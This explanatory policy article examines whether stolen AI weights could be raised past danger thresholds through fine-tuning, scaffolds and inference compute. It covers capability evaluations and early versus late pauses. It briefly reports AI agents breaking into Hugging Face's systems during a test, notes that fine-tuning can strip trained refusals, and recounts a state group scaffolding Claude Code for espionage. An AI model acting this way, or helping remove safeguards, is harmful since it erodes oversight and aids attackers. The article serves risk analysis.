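# Stolen AI models made more dangerous by fine-tuning, scaffolding and extra inference compute

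## Model weights, danger thresholds and pauses

The AI models behind services such as ChatGPT and Claude are stored as very large files of numbers called weights. Anyone with a copy of a model's weights and enough computers can run the model, train it further, connect it to new tools, or let it work on a problem for longer than its developer ever did. Many AI companies test new models for dangerous abilities and have said that they will add safeguards, or stop, when a model reaches a certain level. A model that falls short of that level in its developer's tests could still reach it after being stolen, if the thief improves it in these ways. A developer that pauses below the level may therefore be wrong to assume that a thief would gain little from the weights.

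### What weights are and where they come from

A modern AI model is a neural network, made of layers of simple processing units that pass numbers to one another. Each connection between units has a strength, called a weight. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) explains training as adjusting these weights when the model makes mistakes, so that it does better next time. The model's abilities, in chemistry or programming for example, come from the values the weights end up with, and nobody writes them in by hand.

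Developers first pre-train a model on billions or trillions of examples of text, pictures or sound, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. This produces a "base model" that has broad knowledge but isn't specialised for any task. Post-training then refines the base model, usually with far less computing power and a good deal of human labour. It includes supervised fine-tuning, where the model learns from a collection of examples in one field, such as radiological images, and reinforcement learning, where the model attempts tasks and a scoring procedure rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. Developers also use post-training to teach a model to refuse harmful requests.

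Building a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to Bengio and colleagues. They also report that improvement came largely from bigger models and more pre-training before 2025, but has since come increasingly from post-training and from extra computing power at the time of use. This change is much of the reason the objection is strong, because both methods start from a finished set of weights, and somebody other than the developer could, at least in principle, apply them.

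### What a copy leaves behind

Ordinary users have no access to the weights. They send requests to the developer's computers, which run the model and send back an answer, so the developer can monitor use and intervene. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the layers of protection around GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. OpenAI trained Astra to refuse requests for forbidden help with cyberattacks. Separate programs scan the traffic for abuse, other systems look for abusers afterward, and accounts that seem risky face stricter limits.

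The scanning, account limits and monitoring are part of OpenAI's service, so they don't protect a stolen copy of the model. The refusals are trained into the weights and would be copied with them, but they may not last long. *Hazards from Increasingly Accessible Fine-Tuning of Downloadable Foundation Models* (Chan, Bucknall et al., 2023) called the safety training methods of the time fragile and easy to remove. It also pointed out that anyone who has the weights can add abilities by fine-tuning, without paying for pre-training again.

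An open-weight model is one whose weights the developer has published for anyone to download. It is the closest legal substitute for a stolen model, because a researcher can do almost anything to it that a thief could do to a stolen one, and can publish the results. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that the best open-weight models trail the leading private models by only several months. It also recommends that worst-case assessments of open-weight models include malicious fine-tuning, since people can alter the models after release.

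RAND (2024), a policy research organisation, studied how to keep private model weights private, interviewing 32 experts from government, the security industry, AI companies and elsewhere. The study covered only theft, copying or mimicry of the weights of frontier models, meaning models at least as capable as the best of their time. It set aside training data, source code and the misuse of legitimate access, though RAND considered these important too.

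RAND singled out the weights partly because they contain the results of all the expensive work of building a model. A rival who wants to rebuild a model needs the chips, the data and the algorithmic refinements; RAND cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief with the weights needs only the model's architecture (the layout of the network), which the structure of the weights may reveal, and computing power to run the model, which RAND estimated at less than half a cent per thousand tokens. Tokens are the pieces of text, often parts of words, that a model reads and writes, and three English words make about four of them. At that price, 100,000 tokens, about the length of a novel, would cost less than fifty cents. The estimate dates from 2024 and covers only running the model as it stands, which takes much less than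 improving it.

There was also a practical reason to focus on protecting weights. An architecture is small enough for an engineer to memorize, and many engineers need to know it. Much training data comes from public sources. But the weights of a frontier model run to terabytes, and most people who use them never need to read the whole file, so a company has some hope of noticing or blocking a copy. RAND saw no value in guarding particular copies of a model once it was public. By its count, at least one of the most capable models of its day, and arguably two, had already leaked irreversibly.

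### Three ways to get more from the same weights

Suppose a firm wants its bookkeeper to do a better job on an unusually difficult tax return than they normally would.

Fine-tuning trains a finished model further, on examples or by reinforcement learning, using far less data and computing power than the original training. It can add a specialised skill, much as a bookkeeper might learn tax law in a two-week course.

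A scaffold is software around a model that gives it tools, memory, plans or helper copies of itself without changing its weights. It is like giving a bookkeeper a spreadsheet, a filing cabinet, a checklist and a couple of assistants, but no new training.

Inference compute is the computing power used to run a model on a task, often counted in tokens. With more of it, a model can work on the task for longer, or try it several times and compare the answers, as a bookkeeper could if given a week for a tax return instead of an afternoon.

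Developers themselves use fine-tuning, scaffolding and extra inference compute. An AI agent, in the usual sense, is a model inside a scaffold that lets it browse the web, operate a computer and keep notes. A "reasoning" model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, which uses more tokens on each question. A thief would continue with methods the developer had already applied, perhaps with more effort in one narrow direction.

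### How developers test for danger

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model could help someone do serious harm in a particular domain, such as cyberattack or biological weapons. Because it would be too dangerous to have the model help build a real weapon, testers score it on proxy tasks, which are safer exercises that call on similar skills. The score is evidence of whether the model has reached a capability threshold, a level of ability in a dangerous domain at which a developer or a law requires stronger safeguards or a halt. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, counted twelve companies with published safety policies. Every policy in METR's original 2024 comparison used capability thresholds.

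OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which the company applied to Astra and has since said it will revise, is a fairly typical case. OpenAI first identifies how a model might contribute to a catastrophe and records the ability it would need to do so. It then runs automated tests, each with an "indicative threshold", a score fixed in advance that suggests the model may have reached the dangerous level. The biology questions cover five stages, from the first idea for a weapon to its release, and include how to fix a failed laboratory procedure. If the scores leave doubt, OpenAI can order slower and more expensive work, such as expert testing or laboratory studies. An internal Safety Advisory Group weighs the evidence and makes recommendations to the company's leadership.

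To approximate what a determined attacker could get out of the model, OpenAI's testers use its most capable settings, a version that almost never refuses, and the best scaffolds available at the time. The same weights could score differently with a different scaffold or a larger token budget.

OpenAI defines its two thresholds, High and Critical, in words. A High model requires strong safeguards before release and tighter security. A Critical model also requires safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI means to release it. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can produce "functional zero-day exploits of all severity levels" for many well-defended, important real-world systems without human intervention. (A zero-day exploit is a working attack on a flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about.) A model is also Critical if it can devise and carry out a novel attack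 on a hardened target given only a high-level goal. In either case, OpenAI is to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that meet the Critical standard.

Astra was the first model to get that rating. It scored 100% on ExploitBench, a benchmark for turning known flaws into working attacks, but OpenAI worried that the model's training data might have included the test material. The company therefore built a new test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra did far better on it than its predecessor, and also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. Experts then tried it on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, and it built working attacks on both. OpenAI based its conclusion on the benchmarks and the experts' findings together, which is probably how any threshold written in ordinary language has to be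 applied.

### Early and late pauses

A pause is early if it begins before the developer has trained a model that clearly crosses a capability threshold, and late if it begins afterward.

The difference depends on which weights already exist when work stops. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025), a proposal for running a single large AI project safely, lists points at which managers could pause, including before pre-training, between pre-training and post-training, before staff begin to use the model, and before the model gets access to further systems or data. A pause before pre-training leaves no new weights. At every later point, the expensive pre-training is finished and the weights exist, so if the model turns out to be over a danger threshold, the pause is late even if the managers meant it to be early.

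*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, argues for stopping early. It contends that once someone has trained a system that can cause a catastrophe merely by running, governments have to control both running and training models. It would set conservative limits because nobody can reliably predict when a dangerous ability will appear.

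The events around Astra came closer to a late pause. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out a Critical rating for the model. It suspended internal work on Astra that did not meet its new security requirements, and it strengthened the protection and encryption of model weights. Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release. OpenAI paused partly because of Astra and partly because other agents, during a cybersecurity test, had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August, while smaller-scale training continued. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, after judging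 its safeguards sufficient. The halt was short and partial, and the weights of a model that OpenAI was about to rate Critical existed throughout.

Theft matters to both kinds of pause because a thief doesn't have to stop when the developer does. After a late pause, the thief gets a model that is already over the threshold, without the filters and monitoring, and doesn't need to improve it. After an early pause, the thief gets a model that tested below the threshold, so the value of the theft depends on how much fine-tuning, better scaffolds and more inference compute can improve it. A long pause also gives the thief time, and other people may publish better ways of doing all three in the meantime.

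Company policies treat theft as a possible cause of catastrophe. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) makes a recommendation for developers of models that can help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons. They should give a strong argument that neither their products nor "theft of model weights" would make individuals and small teams significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm. But the recommendation applies to models that already have this ability, much as OpenAI's High security controls apply to models that have reached the High threshold. A model that tests just below the threshold does not trigger the extra protection, and an early pause may leave such a model in storage.

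## The argument that an early pause still leaves something dangerous to steal

A developer that pauses after training a dangerous model has to guard it for as long as the pause lasts. Spies, criminals and the developer's own staff may all want a copy, and one theft is enough because nobody can recall a stolen copy. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites research suggesting that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most sophisticated and best-resourced attackers. In its strongest form, the argument for an early pause is that a developer that stops before training such a model avoids this problem. A thief could then take only models that the developer had already tested and found to be below the threshold, so a theft would yield nothing dangerous.

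### Who has argued for early pauses, and who doubts them

No prominent advocate of a pause seems to have made the claim in quite those terms, but it follows fairly naturally from what several have written. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has drafted plans for an international halt, have come closest. In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) wrote that authorities could stop models from spreading by "preventing them from being trained in the first place".

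Barnett (2026) argues in *The Closing Window* that training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 specialised chips, which a government has some chance of finding and monitoring, but the finished model can run on a few. Ordinary training also leaves many copies and intermediate versions of the model on different machines, and nobody knows how to prove to a rival state that all of them have been deleted. Barnett concludes that "it would be far less costly to avoid training dangerous models at all". In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) propose a worldwide cap on the computing power used in training, partly so that governments can act "before potentially uncontrollable capabilities emerge".

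These are arguments against creating the dangerous model. The advocates mostly assume that the models that already exist when a pause begins would be safe if stolen. MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would halt dangerous progress while keeping access to "current, safe AI applications". Barnett would also let people keep running existing models, on the grounds that they are not catastrophically dangerous.

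However, Barnett's definition of "catastrophically dangerous" covers any model that somebody could modify to cause catastrophic harm or to help build another model that would. On that definition the claim is true, because a thief can't make a model dangerous if nobody can. But the developer then has to know, before stopping, what other people could turn its weights into. Barnett's answer to such uncertainty, like the draft treaty's, is to act early and conservatively.

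Holden Karnofsky, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, stated the objection three years earlier in *We're Not Ready* (2023). He argued that if a model's weights leaked widely, it would be "hard to rule out that model becoming more dangerous later" through "post-training enhancements", such as better fine-tuning methods and data, new tools, and new ways of getting a model to reason. He treated this as a reason to pause earlier, and concluded that the world should ideally pause at once, since even a model slightly bigger than the best of 2023 would add to the risk.

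PauseAI, which campaigns for a pause, makes a similar concession. It proposes a limit of 10^25 arithmetic operations for training a large general model, but its *Pausing AI development might go wrong. How to mitigate the risks?* admits that "we cannot be certain that this threshold is safe", because changes in training data, training algorithms or the way people run a model can improve it greatly. PauseAI's *Mitigating pause failures* also supports a pause on relevant algorithmic and runtime improvements, but expects it to be harder to enforce because software is harder to trace than chips.

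Others doubt early pauses altogether. Daniel Tan, in a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum, questioned whether stopping large training runs would stop progress, now that gains increasingly come from inference compute. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because the models of that period were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones. Amodei now wants a slower pace, and perhaps an extra year or two before models reach critical capability, but in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) he called stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable". If researchers learn the most from models just short of the dangerous level, they will want to spend the extra time on those models, which are also the ones a thief would need to improve the least.

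*Coordinated Pausing*, a 2023 paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, describes a scheme in which the pause comes even later. Developers test their trained models and pause together when one shows dangerous capabilities. By then the weights already exist, so the pause still leaves something to steal.

### Capability depends on the user as well as the weights

Some notation makes the objection easier to check. Let C be an AI system's capability in one dangerous domain, such as cyberattack, measured on a single scale. We write it as C(w, e, b) because it depends on the model's weights w, enhancements e such as tools, scaffolds and fine-tuning, and the inference budget b, which is the computing power available for each task. Fine-tuning changes the weights, but for simplicity w means the weights as stolen and e covers all later work.

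The developer tests with its own enhancements and budget, and measures C(w, e₁, b₁). The thief uses others, and reaches C(w, e₂, b₂). If T is the capability threshold, the objection needs

C(w, e₁, b₁) < T ≤ C(w, e₂, b₂).

Headroom is the difference between the two scores, C(w, e₂, b₂) − C(w, e₁, b₁). The thief reaches the threshold if the headroom is at least T − C(w, e₁, b₁), the margin the developer thought it had left. Headroom can also be negative, because a thief with worse tools and fewer chips than the developer's testers will get less out of the model than they did.

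*Position* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI, calls such improvements "non-model gains" because they don't depend on a better base model. One kind comes from extra inference compute, and another from scaffolds, tools and narrow fine-tuning. The paper also describes "asset gains", which come from combining a model with something its developer doesn't have, such as undisclosed software flaws or unpublished data on dangerous pathogens. An intelligence service could therefore put things into e₂ that no company could have included in e₁.

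The gains also affect one another. An AI agent for cyberattack may do better than the bare model because its scaffold helps it look for flaws and extra inference compute lets it try many exploits. Either might achieve much less alone. Goemans and colleagues suggest that simple tools add less as models improve, while elaborate systems of cooperating agents can add more to a strong model than to a weak one. If so, a developer can't measure the gain on last year's model and simply add it to this year's score.

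### The four premises

The objection as a whole rests on four premises.

1. The developer's tests use particular enhancements and a particular inference budget, e₁ and b₁.
2. Headroom can be as large as the distance from the test score to T, or larger.
3. Some thief can supply e₂ and b₂.
4. The thief gets more from the stolen weights than from the best open-weight model with the same improvements.

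The premise that tests use a particular set-up is hard to deny, since every score comes from one. For this not to matter, a developer would need a set-up at least as good as any thief's for as long as the weights were worth stealing. Developers are moving in that direction. According to Goemans and colleagues, they increasingly ask "what capabilities can an actor with given resources elicit over a given timespan?" instead of looking for a model's absolute ceiling. But Goemans and colleagues doubt that a developer can anticipate everything outsiders will manage. The timespan is also a problem for a pause, which might last for years after the tests, because testers can use only the scaffolds that exist at the time.

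The argument depends most on the premise about headroom, which only evidence can settle. The premise would be false if the weights themselves capped performance a little above the test score. Goemans and colleagues take this possibility seriously, noting that many of the best-known successes with scaffolds used frontier or near-frontier models. One was Google's Big Sleep, the first agent built on a language model to discover a zero-day flaw. This pattern is reassuring about old and weak weights, but much less so about a company that pauses at the frontier, because its stored model is the kind that a good scaffold seems to require.

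Headroom would also shrink if developers could make weights that resist further training. Barnett and colleagues list such models among their tools for a halt, along with models that run only on particular hardware, which would be harder for a thief to use. In 2025 they gave both their lowest rating for technological readiness, which they reserve for ideas that lack a working prototype.

The argument assumes that a thief can supply the improvements, which would be false if the work took chips, engineers or data that only a leading AI company has. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) makes this case for inference compute, arguing that running stolen weights at anything like the scale of today's leading services would cost much more than the training the thief had avoided paying for. That would matter to a commercial rival, but much less to someone who wanted help with a single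 attack, because they would need a tiny fraction of the computing power that a service with millions of users consumes. Barnett suggests that dangerous amounts of inference might be feasible only on large clusters of chips, which inspectors would already be monitoring under an international treaty, but there are no such inspectors when a company pauses on its own.

The comparison with open-weight models decides whether the theft matters. If w₀ is the best open-weight model, the clearest case is

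C(w₀, e₂, b₂) < T ≤ C(w, e₂, b₂),

where the stolen model reaches the threshold and the free one doesn't. If the free model also reached it, the world would have a serious problem, but the theft would not have created it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that closed models are still more capable on average. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) judges that the gap has narrowed considerably. Extra inference compute can hide some of what remains. Goemans and colleagues cite the open-weight model DeepSeek-V3.2, which beat the generally stronger Gemini 3 on several benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens.

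How attractive a stored model is to thieves depends heavily on who pauses. If one company stops alone and the gap between its model and open-weight models stays narrow, open-weight developers will soon match it, and thieves will have little reason to steal it. If everyone stops, the stored model keeps its lead for as long as the pause lasts. Many advocates of a pause want a long international one, but that kind would keep stolen weights ahead of the free alternatives for longest.

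### An example with two models and three thieves

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a 100-point scale measures cyberattack ability and the threshold T is 70. A developer has two models in storage. Model A scored 66 in the developer's tests and Model B scored 50. The best open-weight model scores 47 on the same tests.

Three kinds of thief are interested in the model. A lone criminal has a few rented chips and a scaffold from the internet. A criminal group has several good engineers, a few hundred chips and a private collection of working exploits to use as training examples. An intelligence service has thousands of chips, expert hackers and a stock of secret software flaws. Each could get the following scores.

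| User (all scores invented; T = 70) | Model A | Model B | Best open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's testers | 66 | 50 | 47 |
| Lone criminal | 62 | 46 | 43 |
| Criminal group | 75 | 57 | 53 |
| Intelligence service | 88 | 68 | 64 |

The developer could truthfully announce that both models had tested below the threshold, Model A by four points and Model B by 20. But the criminal group has nine points of headroom with Model A and the intelligence service has 22, so both can push it over the threshold. The lone criminal gets a lower score than the testers did and stays below. Model B stays below the threshold even for the intelligence service, whose 18 points of headroom leave it two points short.

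The last column shows how much each theft adds compared with downloading the open-weight model. The criminal group gains four points by stealing Model B, which is hardly worth the risk of a break-in. It gains 22 points by stealing Model A, enough to cross the threshold.

Suppose the pause lasts two years, and in that time researchers publish methods that let the intelligence service get another five points out of every model. Model B reaches 73 and is over the threshold, though nobody has changed the file in the developer's storage. The old open-weight model reaches 69, just short of it. The service would therefore still need to steal Model B, unless someone had released a better open-weight model in the meantime. But if software companies spent the two years fixing flaws, an attacker might need more than 70 points to do the same damage.

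Whether a model is "below the threshold" therefore depends on who is using it. Model A is below it for the testers and the lone criminal, but above it for the other two users. A lone criminal who steals Model A could also sell it to the group or post it online, and Barnett notes that even when weights reach only a limited circle, it is extremely difficult to verify that nobody has copied them further. The developer has to judge the model by what the most capable user likely to end up with it could do, even if that user had no part in the theft.

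### What it would mean for a thief to gain "nothing valuable"

A developer who expects a thief to gain nothing valuable might mean that the stolen weights would be harmless, less dangerous than a more advanced model, or useless.

The claim that an early pause leaves nothing dangerous to steal is false if the premises about tests, headroom and means hold for even one person likely to get the weights. In the example, they hold immediately for Model A and after two years for Model B. Comparing the stolen model with open-weight models helps decide whether the theft is to blame for the danger, but the improved model is dangerous either way.

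The claim that an early pause leaves a less dangerous model to steal still holds. Every thief in the table gets less from Model B than from Model A, and would presumably get even more than that from a model that had tested above 70. To refute the claim, a critic would have to show that a weaker model catches up with a stronger one when the same thief improves both. If elaborate scaffolds add more to strong models, as Goemans and colleagues suggest, the gap would tend to widen. Advocates of an early pause need to show only that the stolen model would be less dangerous, not that it would be harmless, and most of their arguments support this weaker claim. Al Ramiah and colleagues, for instance, want a "substantial safety margin" because capability tests are imprecise, and that margin would be unnecessary if any model below the line were harmless.

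Even without the objection, the stolen weights would be useful. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) points out that a thief can reproduce a model's capabilities without doing the research behind them, which could erase years of a country's technological advantage and intensify a race between rivals. This is true even of a model far below a danger threshold. In the interview *Misaligned Incentives in Pause Scenarios*, a critic of pauses who goes by antra adds that AI systems "convey power and benefits even in covert use", whereas a weapon of mass destruction has few everyday uses and mostly gives its owner power when others know about it. A government could keep a stolen model secret and still use it every day for programming, analysis or research.

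This ordinary value does fall with time, because a thief saves only what it would cost to train an equivalent model today. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* estimates that better algorithms and cheaper chips have been cutting the cost of training a model of a given ability by a factor of about four each year. At that rate, a model that cost $100 million to train would save a thief about $6 million after two years in storage.

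## Tools and scaffolds around an unchanged model

Building a better scaffold is probably the cheapest way to get more capability from stolen weights, because it requires no training run. Scaffolds, which many researchers now call harnesses, are ordinary programs that prompt a model repeatedly and act on its replies.

### How a scaffold works

Suppose somebody wants to fix a bug in a large program. The scaffold sends the model text containing the goal, a list of tools and instructions for requesting them. The model replies with a proposed action, such as opening a file. A model can only produce text, so the scaffold opens the file, adds its contents to the text and calls the model again. The model may then propose changing a line and running a test. The scaffold carries out each request and returns the result, including any error messages, until the test passes or the budget runs out.

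On a long task, this text soon becomes too long for the model to use well. The scaffold can then have the model keep a file of notes on what it has tried and reread them later. It can also hand subtasks to other copies of the model, all running on the same weights. One copy might plan the work, several others might each do one part with only the material for that part, and another might check the results.

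A bare language model takes in one piece of text and puts out another. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) point out in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* that this makes it poorly suited to work that involves subtasks, trial and error or memory. Mistakes also accumulate. If a task has 50 steps and the model gets each one right 98% of the time, it will complete the task in only about 36% of attempts. If a scaffold checks every step, catches every mistake and gives the model one more try with the same odds, the success rate rises to about 98%. Real checks miss things, and models often repeat their mistakes, but this is roughly how a scaffold can help a model that fails most long tasks finish some of them.

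A scaffold can also find information that the model would otherwise never see. Kim, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Elicitation or Expansion?*, tested a small open-weight model, Qwen3-8B, on questions that take two searches to answer. On one question involving the producer of the film *Blow Out*, the original scaffold repeated the question as its second search and never found the right article in 128 attempts. An improved scaffold instead searched for the linking item that the model had just identified. It found the article 125 times, and the model answered correctly 122 times.

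Gai, Block and Risteski (2026), in *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations*, give a more general explanation. Their main example is like asking whether a driver can get from one junction to another in a city of one-way streets. Inside a scaffold, the model only has to determine whether a street leads directly from one junction to another. The scaffold keeps a list of the junctions it has reached and those it still has to try, and with enough queries to the model it can find the answer for any map. Gai and colleagues prove that a model with a fixed number of layers can't do this for every map on its own if it answers at once or after very brief written reasoning. The proof assumes a widely believed conjecture about the limits of such computations. The new ability comes from the way the scaffold combines the model's simple answers.

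Researchers have also tried to train a scaffold's benefit into the weights. On competition mathematics, the open-weight model Qwen3-1.7B scored 43.6% inside a scaffold that called it 85 times. The same model, trained on transcripts of those runs and answering in a single call, levelled off near 36%. A model with 4 billion weights, rather than 1.7 billion, closed the gap. A longer chain of written reasoning also closed the gap in a separate test on arithmetic. This may be why current reasoning models need less help with problems they can work through in writing.

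### Measuring the gain in training compute

Ten more points on a mathematics test may be a larger or smaller improvement than ten more points on a programming test. To compare such improvements, Davidson and colleagues converted each one into the extra training compute that would have produced it, which they called the compute-equivalent gain.

1. Train a model as efficiently as possible with an amount of computing power C, and measure its performance, p.
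2. Add the enhancement to a model trained with the same C, and measure the new performance, p*.
3. Estimate C′, the training compute that a model would need to reach p* without the enhancement.
4. Divide C′ by C.

If C′/C is 5, the enhancement raised the score by as much as five times the training compute would have.

Toolformer, a model with 6.7 billion weights, shows how this works. Its makers fine-tuned it to use a calculator, a search engine, a calendar and two other tools. Davidson and colleagues estimated its training at 1.5 × 10²² arithmetic operations, which is C. On questions about facts, mathematics and dates, it beat OpenAI's much larger GPT-3, which had taken about 3.1 × 10²³ operations. Since Toolformer did better than GPT-3, C′ should be larger than GPT-3's training compute, so

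C′/C > (3.1 × 10²³) / (1.5 × 10²²) ≈ 21.

Davidson and colleagues recorded this as a gain of more than 20. The fine-tuning took only about 10¹⁹ operations. They made similar estimates for about a dozen other enhancements, two of which appear below with Toolformer.

| Enhancement | What it adds | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of training compute | Cost of each use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
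| Toolformer | Calculator, search engine and other tools | Above 20 on facts, mathematics and dates | About 0.1% | Unchanged |
| WebGPT | A web browser | Above 13 on long factual questions | About 0.01% | Unchanged |
| LATS agent | A search through many possible solutions | Above 10 on short programming problems | None | About 80 times higher |

Unlike Toolformer and WebGPT, which each combined new tools with a little fine-tuning, LATS (Language Agent Tree Search) left the model's weights unchanged. It tries five continuations at each of up to eight steps and calls the model twice per continuation, for up to 80 calls. GPT-3.5 with LATS beat GPT-4 with a basic prompt on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, even though GPT-4 is a generation newer and used an estimated ten times as much training compute.

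These estimates are now mostly of historical interest. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments and relied on results that other researchers had published, often to promote a new method. The gains were also limited to certain tasks. Toolformer did no better at translation, even with a translation system to call on, so its gain there was 1. GPT-3 and Toolformer belong to different model families, and many of the surveyed models had not used their training compute efficiently, which distorts the ratio. The measure also doesn't work for tasks that no model can do without a scaffold, which include many of the tasks people build scaffolds for. Davidson and colleagues had little confidence in any single figure, but thought the figures together showed that cheap improvements could be equivalent to using 10 to 100 times more training compute. They recommended that developers leave a safety buffer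 in their tests.

The LATS figure needs a caveat. *AI Agents That Matter* (2024) reran LATS with GPT-4 on the 164 HumanEval problems and got a score of 88.0% for $134.50. A much simpler procedure with the same model scored 93.2% for $2.45, about a fiftieth of the cost.

### What has changed since 2023

Tool use was new when Davidson and colleagues wrote, but developers now train models to use tools, so a simple scaffold has less to add. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent design, collected the scores of various scaffolds on software repair tasks. Scores ranged from 33.6% to 53.6% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but only from 73.2% to 77.6% with Claude Opus 4 and 4.5, where a scaffold of roughly 100 lines of code scored 76.8%. The range may have narrowed partly because few easy repairs were left to solve, but a thief would probably still gain little by replacing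 the 100-line scaffold with a more elaborate one, at least for this kind of work.

Goemans and colleagues accept that ordinary tools and prompts no longer make much difference. They divide non-model gains into inference gains, systems gains and asset gains. Inference gains were small for older models but grew after developers used reinforcement learning to train models to reason at length. Systems gains include those from scaffolds and narrow fine-tuning. They are too small to worry about in most products built on AI models, but a few products get better performance from the model than anyone had before.

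Asset gains depend on things that the developer lacks, such as classified weapons research or a government's private cyber range (a closed network for practising attacks). Because these assets are secret, the gains are very hard to estimate. Goemans and colleagues suggest that the gains could be large, citing Davidson and colleagues for the claim that specialised data can be worth a thousandfold increase in training compute. This is weak support, because one of Davidson and colleagues' estimates on that scale is for a model fine-tuned on scientific papers, which are hardly a restricted asset. Davidson and colleagues also thought some of their figures for that model were implausibly high.

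Building a good scaffold takes skill and many trial runs, but Goemans and colleagues observe that anyone can copy the design once it is known. By contrast, a thief has to pay for an inference gain again on every task, and an asset gain is available only to whoever holds the asset. Goemans and colleagues also consider systems gains harder to forecast than inference gains, which tend to follow fairly regular curves, so a developer can't allow for future scaffolds with much confidence.

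### Scaffolds that went beyond the developer's own results

Big Sleep, the Google agent that discovered a zero-day flaw, combines a language model with a code browser for moving around a large program and a debugger for watching the program run. Human security researchers use much the same tools. Google built both the model and the scaffold, so Big Sleep isn't evidence of outsiders getting ahead of a developer, although Goemans and colleagues list several outside teams that have also built systems to find flaws automatically.

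Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group built a complex scaffold around Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, in autumn 2025 and used it for espionage. The group worked through Anthropic's own service and had not stolen any weights. With a stolen copy, it could have run the same kind of scaffold without Anthropic monitoring it.

The clearest case of an outside scaffold beating a developer's own score comes from a harmless task, the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI-2. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns one grid into the other. ARC Prize (2025), which runs the benchmark, found that Google's Gemini 3 Pro solved 31% of the puzzles on its own, at $0.81 each, and 54% inside a scaffold built by Poetiq, a small AI company, at about $31 each. TechTalks' *Beyond raw intelligence* (2025) reported that Gemini 3 Deep Think,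 Google's own way of applying more computation to each puzzle, scored 45% at $77.16 a puzzle. Poetiq beat that score by nine points for less than half the price. It published its code and said the scaffold worked about as well on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, at roughly twice the cost.

ARC Prize calls this kind of scaffold a refinement loop. The model proposes many solutions, the software tests them against the examples in the puzzle, and the model uses the failures to revise its proposals. Each loop ARC Prize had seen by the end of 2025 was built for one kind of task. According to ARC Prize, the method works where the model's training already covers the subject and its answers can be checked. The second condition suggests that refinement loops would help more with cyberattacks than with biological weapons, since software can check within seconds whether an attack on a test machine has worked,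 while a biological procedure may need weeks in a laboratory.

### Comparisons at equal token budgets

Poetiq's scaffold also cost 38 times as much per puzzle as the bare model. Many scaffolds raise scores partly by using more tokens, and a developer could have found that part of the gain by letting the bare model run longer. Several studies in 2026 tried to separate the effect of extra tokens from the effect of the scaffold itself.

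Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, reviewed nine studies of systems in which copies of a model work together. In one study, a single copy answered 67.0% of questions correctly on average. A simple vote among five copies scored 74.7% before they debated, but they scored only 71.5% afterwards, so the debate made the answers worse. Across the nine studies, a team beat a single attempt by a single copy in 123 comparisons. In 53 of these, the advantage disappeared when the single model could also sample several answers.

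Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, gave single models and teams of copies the same number of tokens for reasoning. On questions that required several linked facts, the single model matched or beat the best team, except when the budget was too small for any real reasoning. They explain this with a result from information theory. A summary that one copy writes for another can lose information but can't add any. Teams should therefore help mainly when the material is so long or messy that a single copy uses it poorly.

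Scaffolds with memory and stored skills did no better than a plain web-browsing agent in a test by Hajimiri, Aminbeidokhti and colleagues (2026), *Are Online Skill and Memory Modules Always Worth Their Tokens?* The test compared three scaffolds that learn from earlier tasks with a plain agent that could take 15 steps per task instead of 10, to keep the token budgets roughly equal. With Gemini 3 Flash, the plain agent completed 44.8% of tasks using about 74,000 tokens each, while the scaffolds completed between 39.3% and 41.0% using about 83,000 to 107,000. The plain agent also came first with both of the other models in the main test, and tied for first on a set of office tasks.

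But even that plain agent was a scaffold, since it had a browser, received the result of each action, and could try again. Hajimiri and colleagues' results are evidence against adding extras to this basic loop, not against the loop itself. The questions in Tran and Kiela's test needed no tools, so the test provides little evidence about hacking, where most of the useful information comes back from the machine under attack.

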